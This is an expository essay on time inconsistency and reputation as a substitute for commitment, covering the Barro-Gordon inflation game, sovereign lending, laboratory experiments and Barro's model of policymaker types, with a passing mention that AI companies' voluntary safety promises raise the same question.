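# Reputation in place of binding commitment: inflation promises, sovereign debt and AI safety promises

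## Why would a well-meaning government break its own promise?

Governments make promises that no outside power can force them to keep. A central bank promises low inflation, or a finance ministry borrows abroad and promises to repay. In both cases, other people act on the promise before the government decides whether to honour it. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied what could make such promises believable. One of their main candidates is reputation, where a government keeps its word today so that people will believe it tomorrow. The same question now arises for AI companies, whose safety promises are largely voluntary.

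The central contrast in the literature is between commitment and discretion. Commitment is a restriction on one's own future choice that nobody can undo when the time to act comes. Discretion means choosing the best action in each period, unrestricted by earlier promises. Discretion can lead to worse results than commitment, even though a sensible government that is free to choose can always choose what it would have promised.

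### Time inconsistency

*Time Inconsistency* (Mankiw, 2006), a short primer for economics students, gives the example of a professor who announces a final exam so that students will work hard. Once they have studied, the exam has served its purpose, and the professor is tempted to cancel it to avoid the grading. But students who expect this will not study, so the professor would have done better without the power to cancel.

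This is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when announced is no longer best once others have relied on it. Between September and December, the only change is that the students have done the work. The professor's preferences are the same, and no unexpected news has arrived.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the problem its general form. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that knows how the economy works and wants only to maximise an agreed measure of social welfare. Suppose it settles next year's policy today. The policy then has two effects: it acts directly on next year's outcome, and it also changes what people do this year, because they expect it. By next year people have already acted, so a government choosing afresh weighs only the direct effect. The two choices coincide only if people's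 earlier decisions do not depend on the policy they expect, or if those decisions make no difference to welfare. (Kydland and Prescott's own vocabulary can confuse here. They call the discretionary policy "consistent", because it is the best choice at each date given the situation at that date.)

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. Once houses stand there, however, dams and levees are worth their cost, and a government that does what is best in the circumstances will build them. People know this, so they build the houses. A law against building houses there would have avoided the expense.

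Economists were surprised by how few assumptions the argument needs. Stokey (2003) observed in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that citizens have always complained about greedy rulers and about governments torn between rival groups. But Kydland and Prescott found that even a well-meaning government can have reason to break its promises, in a society where all households are identical, including in their tastes.

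### The one-period inflation game

Kydland and Prescott's most influential example was inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned it into a game small enough to solve by hand. Write π for actual inflation and πᵉ for the inflation the public expected when it agreed its wages and bought its bonds. Surprise inflation is the difference, π − πᵉ. The cost to society in one period is

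z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), with a and b both positive.

The public first forms its expectation of inflation, and then the policymaker picks π to minimize z. The first term is the harm from inflation itself, which quadruples when inflation doubles. Barro and Gordon admit that economists have no very convincing account of why inflation is so harmful, and that without this term the model predicts a great deal of inflation. The second term is the benefit of surprise inflation, which reduces z.

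That benefit has two main sources, and the more familiar is higher employment. Workers and firms set money wages in advance, based on the prices they expect. Dennis (2003), in *Time-Inconsistent Monetary Policies*, describes a central bank that promises 2 percent inflation and workers who believe it and settle for a 2 percent raise. If prices then rise faster, the wage buys less than the workers bargained for, labour becomes cheaper, and firms hire more people. This is a gain only if employment was too low to begin with. Barro and Gordon assume that it was, because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would have been worth doing.

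Government debt also gives a government a reason to break its inflation promise. A bond promises a fixed sum of money, and unexpected inflation reduces what that sum will buy. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so by Barro and Gordon's estimate each extra point of surprise inflation cut the debt's real value by about $10 billion, more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve earned that year by creating money. Surprise inflation is also a tax on bondholders that cannot discourage the loans it taxes, because they have already been made.

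Recent experience suggests that this second channel is large. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (April 2023), the surge of prices in 2021 and 2022 took about 9.4 percentage points of GDP off public debt ratios, which was more than the ratios actually fell. Barro and Bianchi (2023), in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020-2023*, estimate that unexpected inflation paid for about 80 percent of the extra government spending of the pandemic years, though earlier drafts put the share at 40 to 50 percent. Garcia-Macia (2023), in *The Effects of Inflation on Public Finances*, found across a broad set of economies that debt falls when inflation is unexpected, but not when expected inflation rises.

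Now put in numbers. Let a = 1 and b = 10, with inflation in percent and the cost in arbitrary units. One more point of inflation always brings the policymaker a gain of 10, whatever the public expected, while the harm it adds is equal to the inflation rate already reached. So it pays to push inflation up until it stands at 10 percent, and no further. (In general the stopping point is b/a.)

| | Public expects | Government delivers | Surprise | Cost z |
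|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed commitment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheating a trusting public | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
| Discretion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
| Restraint that nobody believed in | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 + 100 = 100 |

Cheating gives the best result, but the public can work that out too. If people expected 4 percent inflation, the policymaker would still choose 10, and anyone could have foreseen that the forecast would be wrong. Only an expectation of 10 percent would prove correct. But when people expect 10 percent, the inflation surprises no one, so the country suffers the harm without the benefit. Employment is no higher and the debt no lighter in real terms than with stable prices, because wages and interest rates already allow for the inflation.

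The last row of the table, calculated from the same formula, shows why a government cannot solve the problem by keeping inflation at zero for a year. If the public expects 10 percent inflation and gets zero, wages are too high for the actual price level and firms lay people off. By the formula, this outcome is twice as bad as delivering the 10 percent that the public expected.

The exact figure of 10 percent depends on the public forecasting perfectly, but the general argument does not. Kydland and Prescott conceded that the rationality of forecasts was "still open to debate" and required only that people can partly predict policy. The argument also doesn't depend on wages or public debt in particular. In a recent model, *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), the central bank is tempted to create surprise inflation because it shifts wealth towards households that have borrowed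 to invest. Households see this temptation and adjust their portfolios, and discretion again leads to higher inflation than commitment.

### Good intentions do not help

The policymaker in this game has no private agenda. Barro and Gordon take the cost z from the preferences of a representative citizen, so an official who inflates is doing what that citizen would want at that moment. Kydland and Prescott write that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". Discretion means choosing what is best given the current situation, which always includes the expectations people have already formed.

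Replacing the official with someone who cares more about the unemployed makes matters worse. If b doubles to 20, discretion produces 20 percent inflation and a loss of 200, with no extra jobs. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the prize committee's background paper for their Nobel in economics, notes that under discretion a policymaker with a strong concern for unemployment ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than one who cares mainly about prices.

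Even if everyone shares the same aims and would gain from a successful inflation surprise, no household has a reason to guess low to help the surprise succeed. Barro (1986) points out, in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, that no single household's forecast moves the economy, so each does best by forecasting as accurately as it can.

A more serious doubt is whether b is above zero. It is zero if the central bank has no wish to push unemployment below its normal level and no interest in eroding the debt. The temptation in this game then disappears, but time inconsistency remains. Dennis describes such a central bank facing a jump in oil prices. Its best response is to raise interest rates and promise to keep them high for a long time, because the promise alone restrains wage and price increases today. Once that has worked, the bank has less reason to keep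 rates high, and people who foresee this will not hold back their wage and price increases. In the models that Dennis and a co-author examined, the resulting loss was typically as bad as a permanent rise in inflation of 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

Kydland and Prescott proposed taking the choice away from the government. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. This would leave little room for surprises, but not every promise can be secured this way.

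### Borrowing by states

A loan to a foreign government has the same structure with higher stakes, because the government wants the loan but would rather not repay it afterwards. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, describes a one-off loan to any kind of borrower. Suppose a project needs $100 million and will return $120 million, and lenders want $105 million back. The borrower gains $15 million by investing and repaying, but $100 million by pocketing the loan and never repaying. Lenders can see this, so they do not lend, and the borrower loses the $15 million it could have made by investing and repaying.

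Courts give a company a strong reason to repay its debts, since a creditor can have them seize the company's assets. This remedy is weak against a state because most of what a government owns lies inside its own borders, where a foreign judgment has little force unless that government chooses to respect it.

A government can default without bad motives too, but the interests differ from those in the inflation game. Surprise inflation falls on the same public that the policymaker is trying to help. Default takes money from foreigners, so a government devoted to its own citizens has a good reason not to repay once it has spent the loan. The outcome without commitment is also more extreme, because lenders never make the loan, whereas the country in the inflation game still functions with 10 percent inflation.

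### Two meanings of reputation

In both games, a government that must make the same choice again next year has more reason to keep its promise, because it may lose the public's or the lenders' trust if it doesn't. Economists use "reputation" for two separate ways this can happen.

Reputation as expected conduct is the public's expectation that good conduct will continue, which a breach would end. Cabral prefers to call it "trust", and describes it as expecting someone to do something. People trust the government because they understand that it would lose more than it gained by a breach, since they would stop trusting it. They already know exactly what kind of government it is, so its past conduct teaches them nothing new. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the theory, note that in this kind of model a firm's long record of good service gives customers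 no reason to think good service more likely now than on the first day.

When reputation is a belief about type, the public is unsure what sort of government it faces. In Barro's model the policymaker is one of two types. The committed type ("type 1" in Barro's paper) cannot or will not break its promise, and always delivers zero inflation. The opportunistic type ("type 2") keeps its promise only while it benefits from doing so. Both have the same tastes as the public and differ only in their ability to bind themselves. The government's reputation is the probability the public assigns to its being the committed type, which the public updates after seeing each year's inflation.

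Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change a government's reputation. Suppose that 20 of 100 new governments are committed and 80 are opportunistic, and that half of the opportunistic ones hold inflation at zero in their first year. The public then sees 60 governments with zero inflation: 20 committed and 40 opportunistic. A government in that group is committed with probability 20/60, or one third. One year of zero inflation has raised its reputation from 20 percent to 33 percent. A single year of high inflation would have cut it to zero, because the committed type never inflates.

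The gain in reputation depends on how many of the opportunists imitate. If all 80 had held inflation at zero, the public would have learned nothing and the figure would have stayed at 20 percent. If none had, one good year would have been proof of commitment, and imitation would have been very tempting. This is why the opportunistic type in these models often follows a mixed strategy, choosing at random between keeping its promise and breaking it, with set probabilities. A policymaker will do this only if the two actions are equally good for it, since otherwise it would take the better one every time.

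Barro adds that the public must see only the resulting inflation rate, not the probabilities the policymaker used to choose it, because a policymaker known to be choosing at random has already shown that it is not the committed type. Barro also concedes that in any equilibrium of this kind, an indifferent policymaker has no particular reason to choose exactly the probabilities the public expects.

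## Can fear of losing the public's trust keep inflation low?

Barro and Gordon asked whether a government's reputation, meaning how the public expects it to act, could keep inflation low without any law or outside authority, even when the government is tempted to inflate every year. In their main example, reputation does keep inflation low, though not quite at zero.

### The repeated game

The one-period inflation game now repeats every year, with no known final date. The government promises a rate of inflation, and the public follows a trigger strategy: it trusts the government until the first breach, then withdraws its trust for a set time. If last year's inflation matched what people expected, they expect the promised rate this year. If it did not, they expect the discretionary rate, which is 10 percent in the running example. Once the government delivers that 10 percent, inflation has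 matched expectations again, and the public goes back to believing the promise. The punishment for a breach is therefore one year at the discretionary rate.

The threat of this punishment is credible because nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out. In a year of discretion, 10 percent is the correct forecast, and Rogoff (1986) points out in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* that a household that forecast anything else would only hurt itself.

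Suppose first that the government promises zero inflation. Its cost is zero if it keeps the promise and −50 if it cheats a public that trusts it, so it gains 50 by cheating. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. The following year, the government suffers the discretionary cost of 50 instead of zero. But it cares somewhat less about next year than about this one. With a discount rate r of 0.1, a cost next year counts for q = 1/(1 + r), or about 0.909, of the same cost today. The loss is then worth about 45.5, which Barro and Gordon call the enforcement. Since 50 is more than 45.5, the government would cheat. The public can do the same calculation, so it never believes the promise.

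A less ambitious promise does better. If the public expects a promised rate π, the government can keep its word or jump to b/a, the discretionary rate. Subtracting one cost from the other gives

temptation = (a/2)(b/a − π)²

enforcement = q(a/2)[(b/a)² − π²].

The government keeps its promise if the temptation is no larger than the enforcement. The term in square brackets equals (b/a − π)(b/a + π), so for any promise below the discretionary rate the condition reduces to b/a − π ≤ q(b/a + π). The lowest rate that satisfies it is

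π = (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q).

With b/a at 10 percent and r at 0.1, that is about 0.48 percent.

| Promised inflation (percent) | Temptation | Enforcement | Does the government keep its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 45.5 | No |
| 0.48 | 45.4 | 45.4 | Yes, but only just |
| 2 | 32.0 | 43.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 12.5 | 34.1 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes, since it has nothing to gain by cheating |

Half a point of inflation makes such a difference because the harm from inflation grows with its square. Raising the promised rate from zero to 0.48 percent barely makes keeping the promise less attractive, so the enforcement hardly changes. But it reduces the temptation to break the promise by almost 5, because part of the inflation that would have been a surprise is now expected. The yearly loss to society is about 0.11, compared with 50 under discretion.

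The result depends heavily on how much the government cares about the future. The lowest enforceable inflation rate is 2 percent at a discount rate of 50 percent, and 3.3 percent at a discount rate of 100 percent. A government that does not care about next year gets 10 percent, the same as if it had no reputation to lose. Barro and Gordon expected governments to discount the future more heavily in wartime, so they predicted high inflation during wars. The lowest enforceable rate also rises in proportion to b, the benefit from surprise inflation, so doubling b raises the rate from 0.48 to 0.95 percent.

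The promised inflation rate can vary with circumstances. Suppose that b is 5 in quiet years and 15 in emergencies, that each is equally likely, and that the public forms its expectations before it knows which kind of year is coming. If enforcement were no problem, the best rule would set inflation at 5 percent in emergencies and −5 percent in quiet years. People would correctly expect zero on average, and the average loss would be −12.5, which is better than the zero loss from never inflating. Under this rule, the government accepts a recession in quiet years that it could avoid by holding prices steady. Barro and Gordon describe this as an investment in credibility, made when surprise inflation is worth less, that lets the government surprise people when a surprise is worth most. This rule is also slightly too ambitious to enforce, and the best enforceable version adds 0.48 percentage points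 to inflation in both kinds of year.

### Longer and harsher punishments

The shortfall at zero inflation comes from the assumption that distrust lasts only one year. If it lasts two, the enforcement behind a promise of zero inflation is 45.5 for the first year plus 41.3 for the second. The total of 86.8 exceeds the temptation of 50, so the promise is enforceable. With two years of distrust, this holds for any discount rate up to about 62 percent. If one breach ends trust permanently, the limit rises to 100 percent.

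In this model, longer punishments appear to do no harm. The government always keeps an enforceable promise, so the public never has to carry out the punishment, and threatening a longer one supports a better outcome. Barro and Gordon compare endless distrust to capital punishment. They add that the argument weakens once accidents can push inflation above the promised rate, because the public then sometimes carries out the punishment, and a long one is harmful. If the punishment had zero length, the government would regain its reputation at once and lose nothing by breaking a promise, so only discretionary inflation would be credible.

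The public can also punish a breach more harshly instead of for longer. Rogoff shows that after a breach it could expect inflation above the discretionary rate, say 11 percent for one year. The government would rather deliver 10 percent, but it will deliver 11 if that is the condition for regaining trust, since the extra point adds only 0.5 to its loss. The loss in the year of punishment is then 60.5, or 55 after discounting, which is enough to enforce zero inflation. Rogoff did not think people were likely to behave this way, but offered the example to show how many different outcomes the theory allows.

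### A known final year

Fear of losing the public's trust can keep inflation low only if the government expects to need that trust later. Suppose everyone knows that the game will end after ten years. In year ten the government has no trust left to protect, so it delivers 10 percent inflation whatever it has promised, and the public expects this. Breaking its promise in year nine then brings no later penalty, because inflation will be 10 percent in year ten either way. The same reasoning applies to year eight and every year before it, so no promise is credible even in year one.

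Barro and Gordon reply that nobody knows the final date. A game that might end in any given year works just like an endless game with a less patient government. If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, q falls from 0.909 to 0.818 and the lowest enforceable rate rises from 0.48 to 1 percent.

Terms of office are a harder case because their last day is usually known. But a policymaker who cares even slightly about what happens afterwards still has something to lose in the final year, and Rogoff shows that this can be enough to keep inflation down. In the running example, suppose that a policymaker with a four-year term gives the first year after leaving a weight of only 0.1, and that a successor inherits whatever trust or distrust the policymaker leaves behind. The lowest enforceable rate in the last year is then 6.8 percent. Because that is better than 10 percent, the policymaker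 has some trust to lose in the third year, and 3 percent becomes enforceable. Working back gives 0.9 percent in the second year and 0.5 percent in the first. The collapse argument therefore holds only if policymakers care nothing about what comes after them and the final year has only one possible outcome. If it had a better and a worse outcome, the public could expect the better after good conduct and the worse after a breach.

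Economists have another answer for games with a known end. They assume the public is unsure whether the policymaker is able to break its promise.

### How does the public agree on a threat?

The table above shows that a promise of any inflation rate from 0.48 to 10 percent is enforceable. If people expect 7 percent and would react to any departure by expecting 10, the government's best choice is to deliver 7. Delivering 2 percent instead would put people out of work that year and earn the government no trust for the next. For each rate, the possible punishments also vary in length and severity, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose among them.

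Rogoff's central criticism was that these models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". Households don't have to cooperate, but each one's best forecast depends on what the others expect. Millions of people who never meet have no obvious way to settle on the same promised rate, or on how long to distrust a government that breaks its promise. If half the public forgives after a year and the other half after five, the government faces neither of the threats in the model, because each assumes that everyone forgives at the same time.

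Barro and Gordon suggested that the government could solve part of the problem by announcing a rate at the start. If that rate lies in the enforceable range, they assume that people adopt it as the standard for judging the government, so the government announces the best rate in that range. Rogoff was "extremely uncomfortable" with this, since a government has every reason to make false announcements and the public has little reason to listen. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a government would gain by keeping to an announced rate of 0.48 percent if the public took it as the standard. But the announcement cannot make people adopt that standard, and it does not settle how long the punishment lasts.

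Rogoff also objected that, in the model, a government that promises 0.48 percent inflation and delivers 0.6 loses as much trust as one that delivers 10. He found it more natural to assume that expectations rise a little after a small breach and a lot after a large one. That assumption might rule out many of the competing outcomes, but he warned that it could also rule out the good ones. He concluded that it was too soon to say that reputation had weakened the case for legal limits on monetary policy.

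### Paid subjects in the role of central banker

Theory alone cannot determine which of these outcomes people would reach, but an experiment can test this. *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment* (Duffy and Heinemann, 2021) reports such an experiment with students in Berlin and Pittsburgh. Each group had one central banker and four forecasters. The instructions described two containers of water and never mentioned inflation or unemployment, so that opinions about real monetary policy would not influence the students.

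The amount in the first container stood for unemployment and began each round at about 140. The four forecasters guessed how much water would end up in the second container, which stood for inflation, and the computer added their average guess to the first. The central banker saw this average and then chose how much water to move from the first container to the second, but a random extra flow meant they couldn't control the amount exactly. Forecasters earned more the closer their guesses came to the result. The central banker earned the most with 120 in the first container and 40 in the second. Because the average guess had been added to the first container, the central banker could bring unemployment down towards 120 only by delivering more inflation than the forecasters had guessed.

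After each round the computer rolled a die, and the game ended on a six. The probability of another round was always 5/6, which took the place of the discount factor q, and players never knew whether a round would be the last. When a game ended, the computer formed new groups and picked new central bankers at random. A session usually had about six games.

The inflation target was 40, and theory predicts 80 if the game is played only once. With repetition, any average between the two is possible in equilibrium. Under the payoff formula, a central banker who cheats when forecasters expect 40 gains about 533 points on average. If the next round then has the 80 outcome, the banker loses 1,600 points, or about 1,333 after allowing for the chance that the game stops first. Even one round of distrust would therefore have been more than enough to enforce the target, unlike in Barro and Gordon's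 own example.

The six main treatments had 80 subjects each, 480 in all. In the commitment treatment, the forecasters saw the central banker's choice before they guessed. Four of the other five added announcements or information to the basic discretionary game. In a seventh treatment, with 56 students in Irvine, committees of three made the decision.

| Treatment | Mean inflation | Mean unemployment |
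|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 45.1 | 140.2 |
| Discretion | 74.8 | 135.9 |
| Discretion with non-binding announcements | 69.4 | 129.4 |
| Discretion, with the central banker's choice revealed afterwards | 78.6 | 132.2 |
| Discretion with both announcements and revealed choices | 77.9 | 132.3 |
| Discretion, with forecasters told of economic shocks in advance | 74.8 | 133.2 |
| Discretion with committees of three | 66.8 | 137.0 |

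Under discretion, average inflation was much closer to 80 than to 40, even though the game was repeated and central bankers had a strong incentive to protect their reputations. Central bankers moved significantly less water under commitment than in any other treatment. The differences among the treatments without commitment were not statistically significant.

The forecasters' behaviour helps to explain this. Duffy and Heinemann estimate that in the basic discretionary game, an extra unit of inflation in one round raised the next round's forecasts by about 0.23. This is the gradual adjustment Rogoff thought natural, not a trigger strategy, and it deters inflation only weakly. A rough calculation from this estimate and the payoff formula suggests that a central banker who looked ahead would still have done best with inflation a little above 70. The four forecasters in a group could not talk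 to one another, and they seem never to have settled on a threat strong enough to deter high inflation. Since even four people in a laboratory seem to have failed at this, Rogoff's doubt that a whole country could do it looks well founded.

Announcements helped for a while. Central bankers could tell the forecasters how much water they intended to move, without being bound by it. The forecasters partly believed them and guessed too low, which brought unemployment closer to the central bankers' target. In the first 15 rounds central bankers earned 91 percent of the best attainable payoff, slightly more than under commitment. By the last 15 rounds this fell to 73 percent, as central bankers moved more water and the forecasters learned to discount the announcements. When forecasters could also see afterwards what the central banker had done, announcements from the start moved their guesses only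 about half as much. The early gain thus came from misplaced trust rather than a reputation the central bankers had earned.

Committees brought inflation down to 66.8, and one of the eight came close to the target. It is hard to say why, because unlike the single central bankers, committee members could discuss each decision and also kept the same role for the whole session, which gave them more experience. Their payoffs were still lower than under commitment.

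In the basic game, unemployment varied more under discretion than under commitment, with a standard deviation of 19.5 against 16.6. Theory predicts the opposite because discretion lets a central bank respond to shocks, which is the usual argument for it. The central bankers responded in the right direction but too weakly, and each new central banker brought a new strategy that the forecasters had to learn.

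### Two games in which reputation did better

An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful answer. In *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve*, Arifovic and Sargent (2003) also paid students to act as policymaker and forecasters. They wanted to test a remark by some economists that central banks could overcome time inconsistency if they would "just do it" by choosing the best inflation rate. They noted that theory doesn't support this as advice, but that the best rate is within the wide range of outcomes theory allows. In nine of their twelve sessions, the policymaker gradually brought inflation down from around the discretionary level to near the best attainable one, though in some of these sessions inflation later rose again for a time.

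Duffy and Heinemann think that timing may explain the difference. In their game, the central banker sees the forecasts before acting and so knows how large a surprise each choice will produce. In Arifovic and Sargent's game, the policymaker and the forecasters decided at the same time, so the policymaker could not aim a surprise at a known forecast. The prediction for a single round is the same under both timings, because a policymaker who can work out what people expect is just as tempted to surprise them as one who sees their forecasts. If timing mattered, it was because deciding simultaneously made the temptation less visible. Duffy and Heinemann defend their version as more realistic because central banks consult surveys and market forecasts before they set policy.

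The experiments also differed in more than timing. Arifovic and Sargent's forecasters did not know the policymaker's aims or how the economy worked, so they could only learn from past inflation. A patient policymaker could teach them to expect low inflation by delivering it. Their game also had a 98 percent chance of continuing after each round, instead of 83 percent, which gave the policymaker much longer to benefit from the results. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so the timing explanation remains a plausible guess.

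Reputation also helped somewhat in a game about taxes. A peasant has a stock of beans and decides how many to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. If each planted bean yields two, the peasant will plant as long as the tax leaves at least half. A dictator who sets the tax after the harvest would take everything, so the peasant plants nothing and both lose. In *Commitment Versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game* (1995), Van Huyck and colleagues found that letting the dictator fix the tax in advance significantly increased efficiency. In 2001, Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters let the same two people play repeatedly, again with a 5/6 chance of another round. The results fell between those for setting the tax after the harvest and those for fixing it in advance, and the pair did better when planting gave a higher return. This fits the theory, since a dictator loses more from the peasant's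 distrust when planting produces a larger taxable gain.

One difference between the peasant-dictator game and the inflation game bears on Rogoff's critique. The single peasant can withdraw trust completely by refusing to plant. None of the four forecasters can do that alone, because the computer averages their guesses. Reputation worked better in the peasant-dictator game, but the games also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

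### What student subjects can show

None of these experiments can show how much inflation a real central bank would produce, because the averages depend on the payoffs and the chance of another round, both of which the experimenters chose. Duffy and Heinemann rely instead on comparisons between treatments, which they expect to carry over because real policymakers and forecasters face similar incentives and uncertainties. Real governments often change their monetary regime because the public has already lost confidence in the old one, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of the crisis. The laboratory avoids this problem because the experimenters assign the regime, and they can make commitment perfect by having the central banker move first.

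The experiments are strong evidence that repetition and a sufficient stake in the future do not by themselves produce low inflation. They are weaker evidence about professional central bankers. In Duffy and Heinemann's main treatments, a student played the central banker for six rounds on average before someone else in the group took over. None of the subjects had read Kydland and Prescott, and no central banker inherited a predecessor's record or had a career at stake. Duffy and Heinemann accept that well-meaning central bankers who understand time inconsistency might learn to do better than their subjects. The results from their committees, which had the most practice, offer some support for this, although seven of the eight still produced inflation well above the target.

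## What changes when the public does not know whether the policymaker is committed?

The threat in Barro and Gordon's model has two weaknesses. It can collapse if everyone knows when the game will end, and it works only if millions of people settle on the same punishment. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, and Barro a year later avoided both problems by assuming that the public does not know which type of policymaker it faces. Reputation in their models is the public's belief about that type.

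### A method from the study of monopoly

The method came from research on price wars. In the 1970s, the game theorist Reinhard Selten set out a puzzle about a chain with shops in twenty towns, where one rival after another decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town would. By the argument about a known final year, the chain should never fight. It has nobody left to deter in the twentieth town, so it would not fight there, and a price war in any earlier town would therefore deter nobody either. Yet common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

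Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added the assumption that rivals see a slight chance that the chain gains from price wars. A chain that shares even one town with a rival shows that it does not gain from price wars, and every later rival will move in. So even a chain that loses money by fighting will fight early on to keep rivals unsure. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that a price war against early entrants can be rational even if it loses money, because it deters later entrants.

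In the monetary version, the policymaker replaces the chain store and zero inflation replaces the price war, so an opportunistic policymaker can pass as a committed one only by keeping inflation at zero.

### Barro's equilibrium, from the last year backwards

In this example, a policymaker enters office in year 0 and leaves after year 10, and everyone knows these dates. As before, discretionary inflation is 10 percent, the discount rate is 10 percent, and each year's loss is half the square of inflation, minus ten times surprise inflation. One in ten potential policymakers is committed, so the public starts with a 10 percent probability that this one is.

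In year 10, the last year, an opportunistic policymaker has no further reason to protect its reputation, so it sets inflation at 10 percent. But the public may not know that the policymaker is an opportunist. If people have seen only zero inflation and put the probability of commitment at 0.55, they expect inflation of 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 percent. The opportunist then creates a surprise of 5.5 points, and its loss for the year is 50 − 55 = −5. If it had inflated earlier, people would expect 10 percent and its loss would be 50. A record of zero inflation therefore reduces its loss in the last year by 55, which gives it a reason to keep inflation at zero in year 9. The model does not need an endless horizon because the outcome in the final year still depends on what the policymaker did before.

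Now consider any earlier year. An opportunist with a clean record lowers that year's cost by exactly 50 if it delivers 10 percent instead of zero, whatever the public expected. If it waits and inflates next year, next year's cost will be −50 + 10πᵉ, where πᵉ is the inflation people will then expect. If it inflates now, next year's cost will be 50. Waiting therefore saves 100 − 10πᵉ next year, and dividing by 1.1 gives the value of that saving today. After next year, both courses lead to the discretionary outcome, so later years drop out of the comparison. The opportunist is indifferent when

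50 = (100 − 10πᵉ)/1.1, which gives πᵉ = 4.5.

In Barro's general notation, πᵉ = (b/a)(1 − r)/2.

Near the end of the term, people's expectations can be correct only if an opportunist is indifferent between inflating now and waiting. Suppose the public's belief that the policymaker is committed stands at 0.10 at the start of year 9. If people were sure that an opportunist would inflate that year, they would take zero inflation as proof of commitment and expect zero in year 10. Waiting would then be worth 90.9, so the opportunist would wait, and people would have been wrong. If they were sure that an opportunist would hold inflation at zero in year 9, they would learn nothing from seeing zero inflation and would expect 9 percent in year 10. Waiting would then be worth only 9.1, so the opportunist would inflate in year 9, and people would again have been wrong. The opportunist must therefore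 randomize between inflating and waiting, with probabilities that make the two equally good for it.

Bayes' rule supplies those probabilities. Write α for the public's belief at the start of a year, and p for the probability that an opportunist with a clean record keeps inflation at zero that year. People expect inflation of 10(1 − α)(1 − p) percent. After a year of zero inflation, their belief becomes

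α / [α + (1 − α)p].

The denominator is the overall chance of zero inflation. When people expect 4.5 percent inflation, that chance is 0.55, so after one year of zero inflation, the probability they assign to the policymaker being committed is its previous value divided by 0.55.

Working backwards from year 10 gives the path of beliefs. An opportunist never imitates in that year, so expected inflation of 4.5 percent requires a belief of 0.55 that the policymaker is committed. The belief must then be 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.303, at the start of year 9 and 0.166 at the start of year 8. Another step back would give 0.092 for year 7, but the public's initial belief of 0.10 is already higher. The opportunist therefore starts randomising in year 7, imitating with the probability that raises the belief from 0.10 to 0.166.

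| Year | Belief in the committed type | Chance that an opportunist with a clean record keeps inflation at zero | Expected inflation (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.557 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.166 | 0.460 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.303 | 0.355 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 4.5 |

The table assumes that the public has seen no inflation so far. Waiting is worth about 55 in year 6 and 91 in earlier years. Both exceed the temptation of 50, so the opportunist is certain to imitate the committed policymaker in those years.

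To see the three phases, picture 1,000 such terms of office, 100 with a committed policymaker and 900 with an opportunist. For seven years all 1,000 deliver zero inflation, and the public learns nothing. In year 7, 399 of the opportunists inflate. Another 270 follow in year 8, 149 in year 9 and the last 82 in year 10. Each breach exposes the policymaker for good, and its country then has 10 percent inflation, fully expected, until the term ends. At the start of year 10, 182 clean records remain, and 100 of them belong to committed policymakers, which is the 0.55 in the table. (Barro's own table of phase lengths gives two years of randomising for these values instead of three. Barro rounded a ratio of logarithms down where the recursion requires rounding up, so the printed figure is a year short whenever the ratio is not a whole number.)

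After a breach in this model, people expect 10 percent because they now know that they face an opportunist, and they keep expecting it because they remember the breach. They therefore do not have to agree on a punishment.

A longer term extends only the first phase. In a term of 40 years, the public would still begin to expect inflation only in the last four. The public's starting belief matters more than the length of the term. If one policymaker in a hundred is committed, an opportunist is certain to imitate a committed policymaker only from year 0 to year 2. If half are committed, this phase lasts until year 8. If fewer than about one in 400 are committed, an opportunist may inflate in the first year. At a discount rate of 100 percent or more, reputation has no effect, because the opportunist always prefers to inflate at once.

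Economists still build models on the same two conditions. In *The Fiscal Alibi* (2026), an opportunistic government can confiscate everything its citizens have produced, which reveals its type, or charge an ordinary levy that an honest government might also charge. A larger levy brings in more today but leaves the government with a worse reputation. Every levy the opportunist uses must give it the same total value, and Bayes' rule then determines how often it uses each one.

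### The price of being doubted

Between years 8 and 10, the probability people assign to the policymaker being committed rises from 0.166 to 0.55, yet they still expect 4.5 percent inflation. They also know that an opportunist who has waited this long is more likely to inflate this year, which exactly offsets their greater confidence in the policymaker. Barro called this "a puzzling finding" and tested whether it came from the simple cost formula. When he added a cost for surprises in either direction, expected inflation oscillated around a fixed level in small, shrinking waves but still had no tendency to fall.

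This hurts a policymaker that really is committed. In years 8 to 10, wages and interest rates allow for 4.5 percent inflation that never comes, so the economy goes through one recession after another. By the formula, the loss in each of these years is 10 × 4.5 = 45, compared with 50 under discretion, so the country gains little from the policymaker keeping its promise. Most of the benefit of commitment comes in the first seven years, when both inflation and expected inflation are zero.

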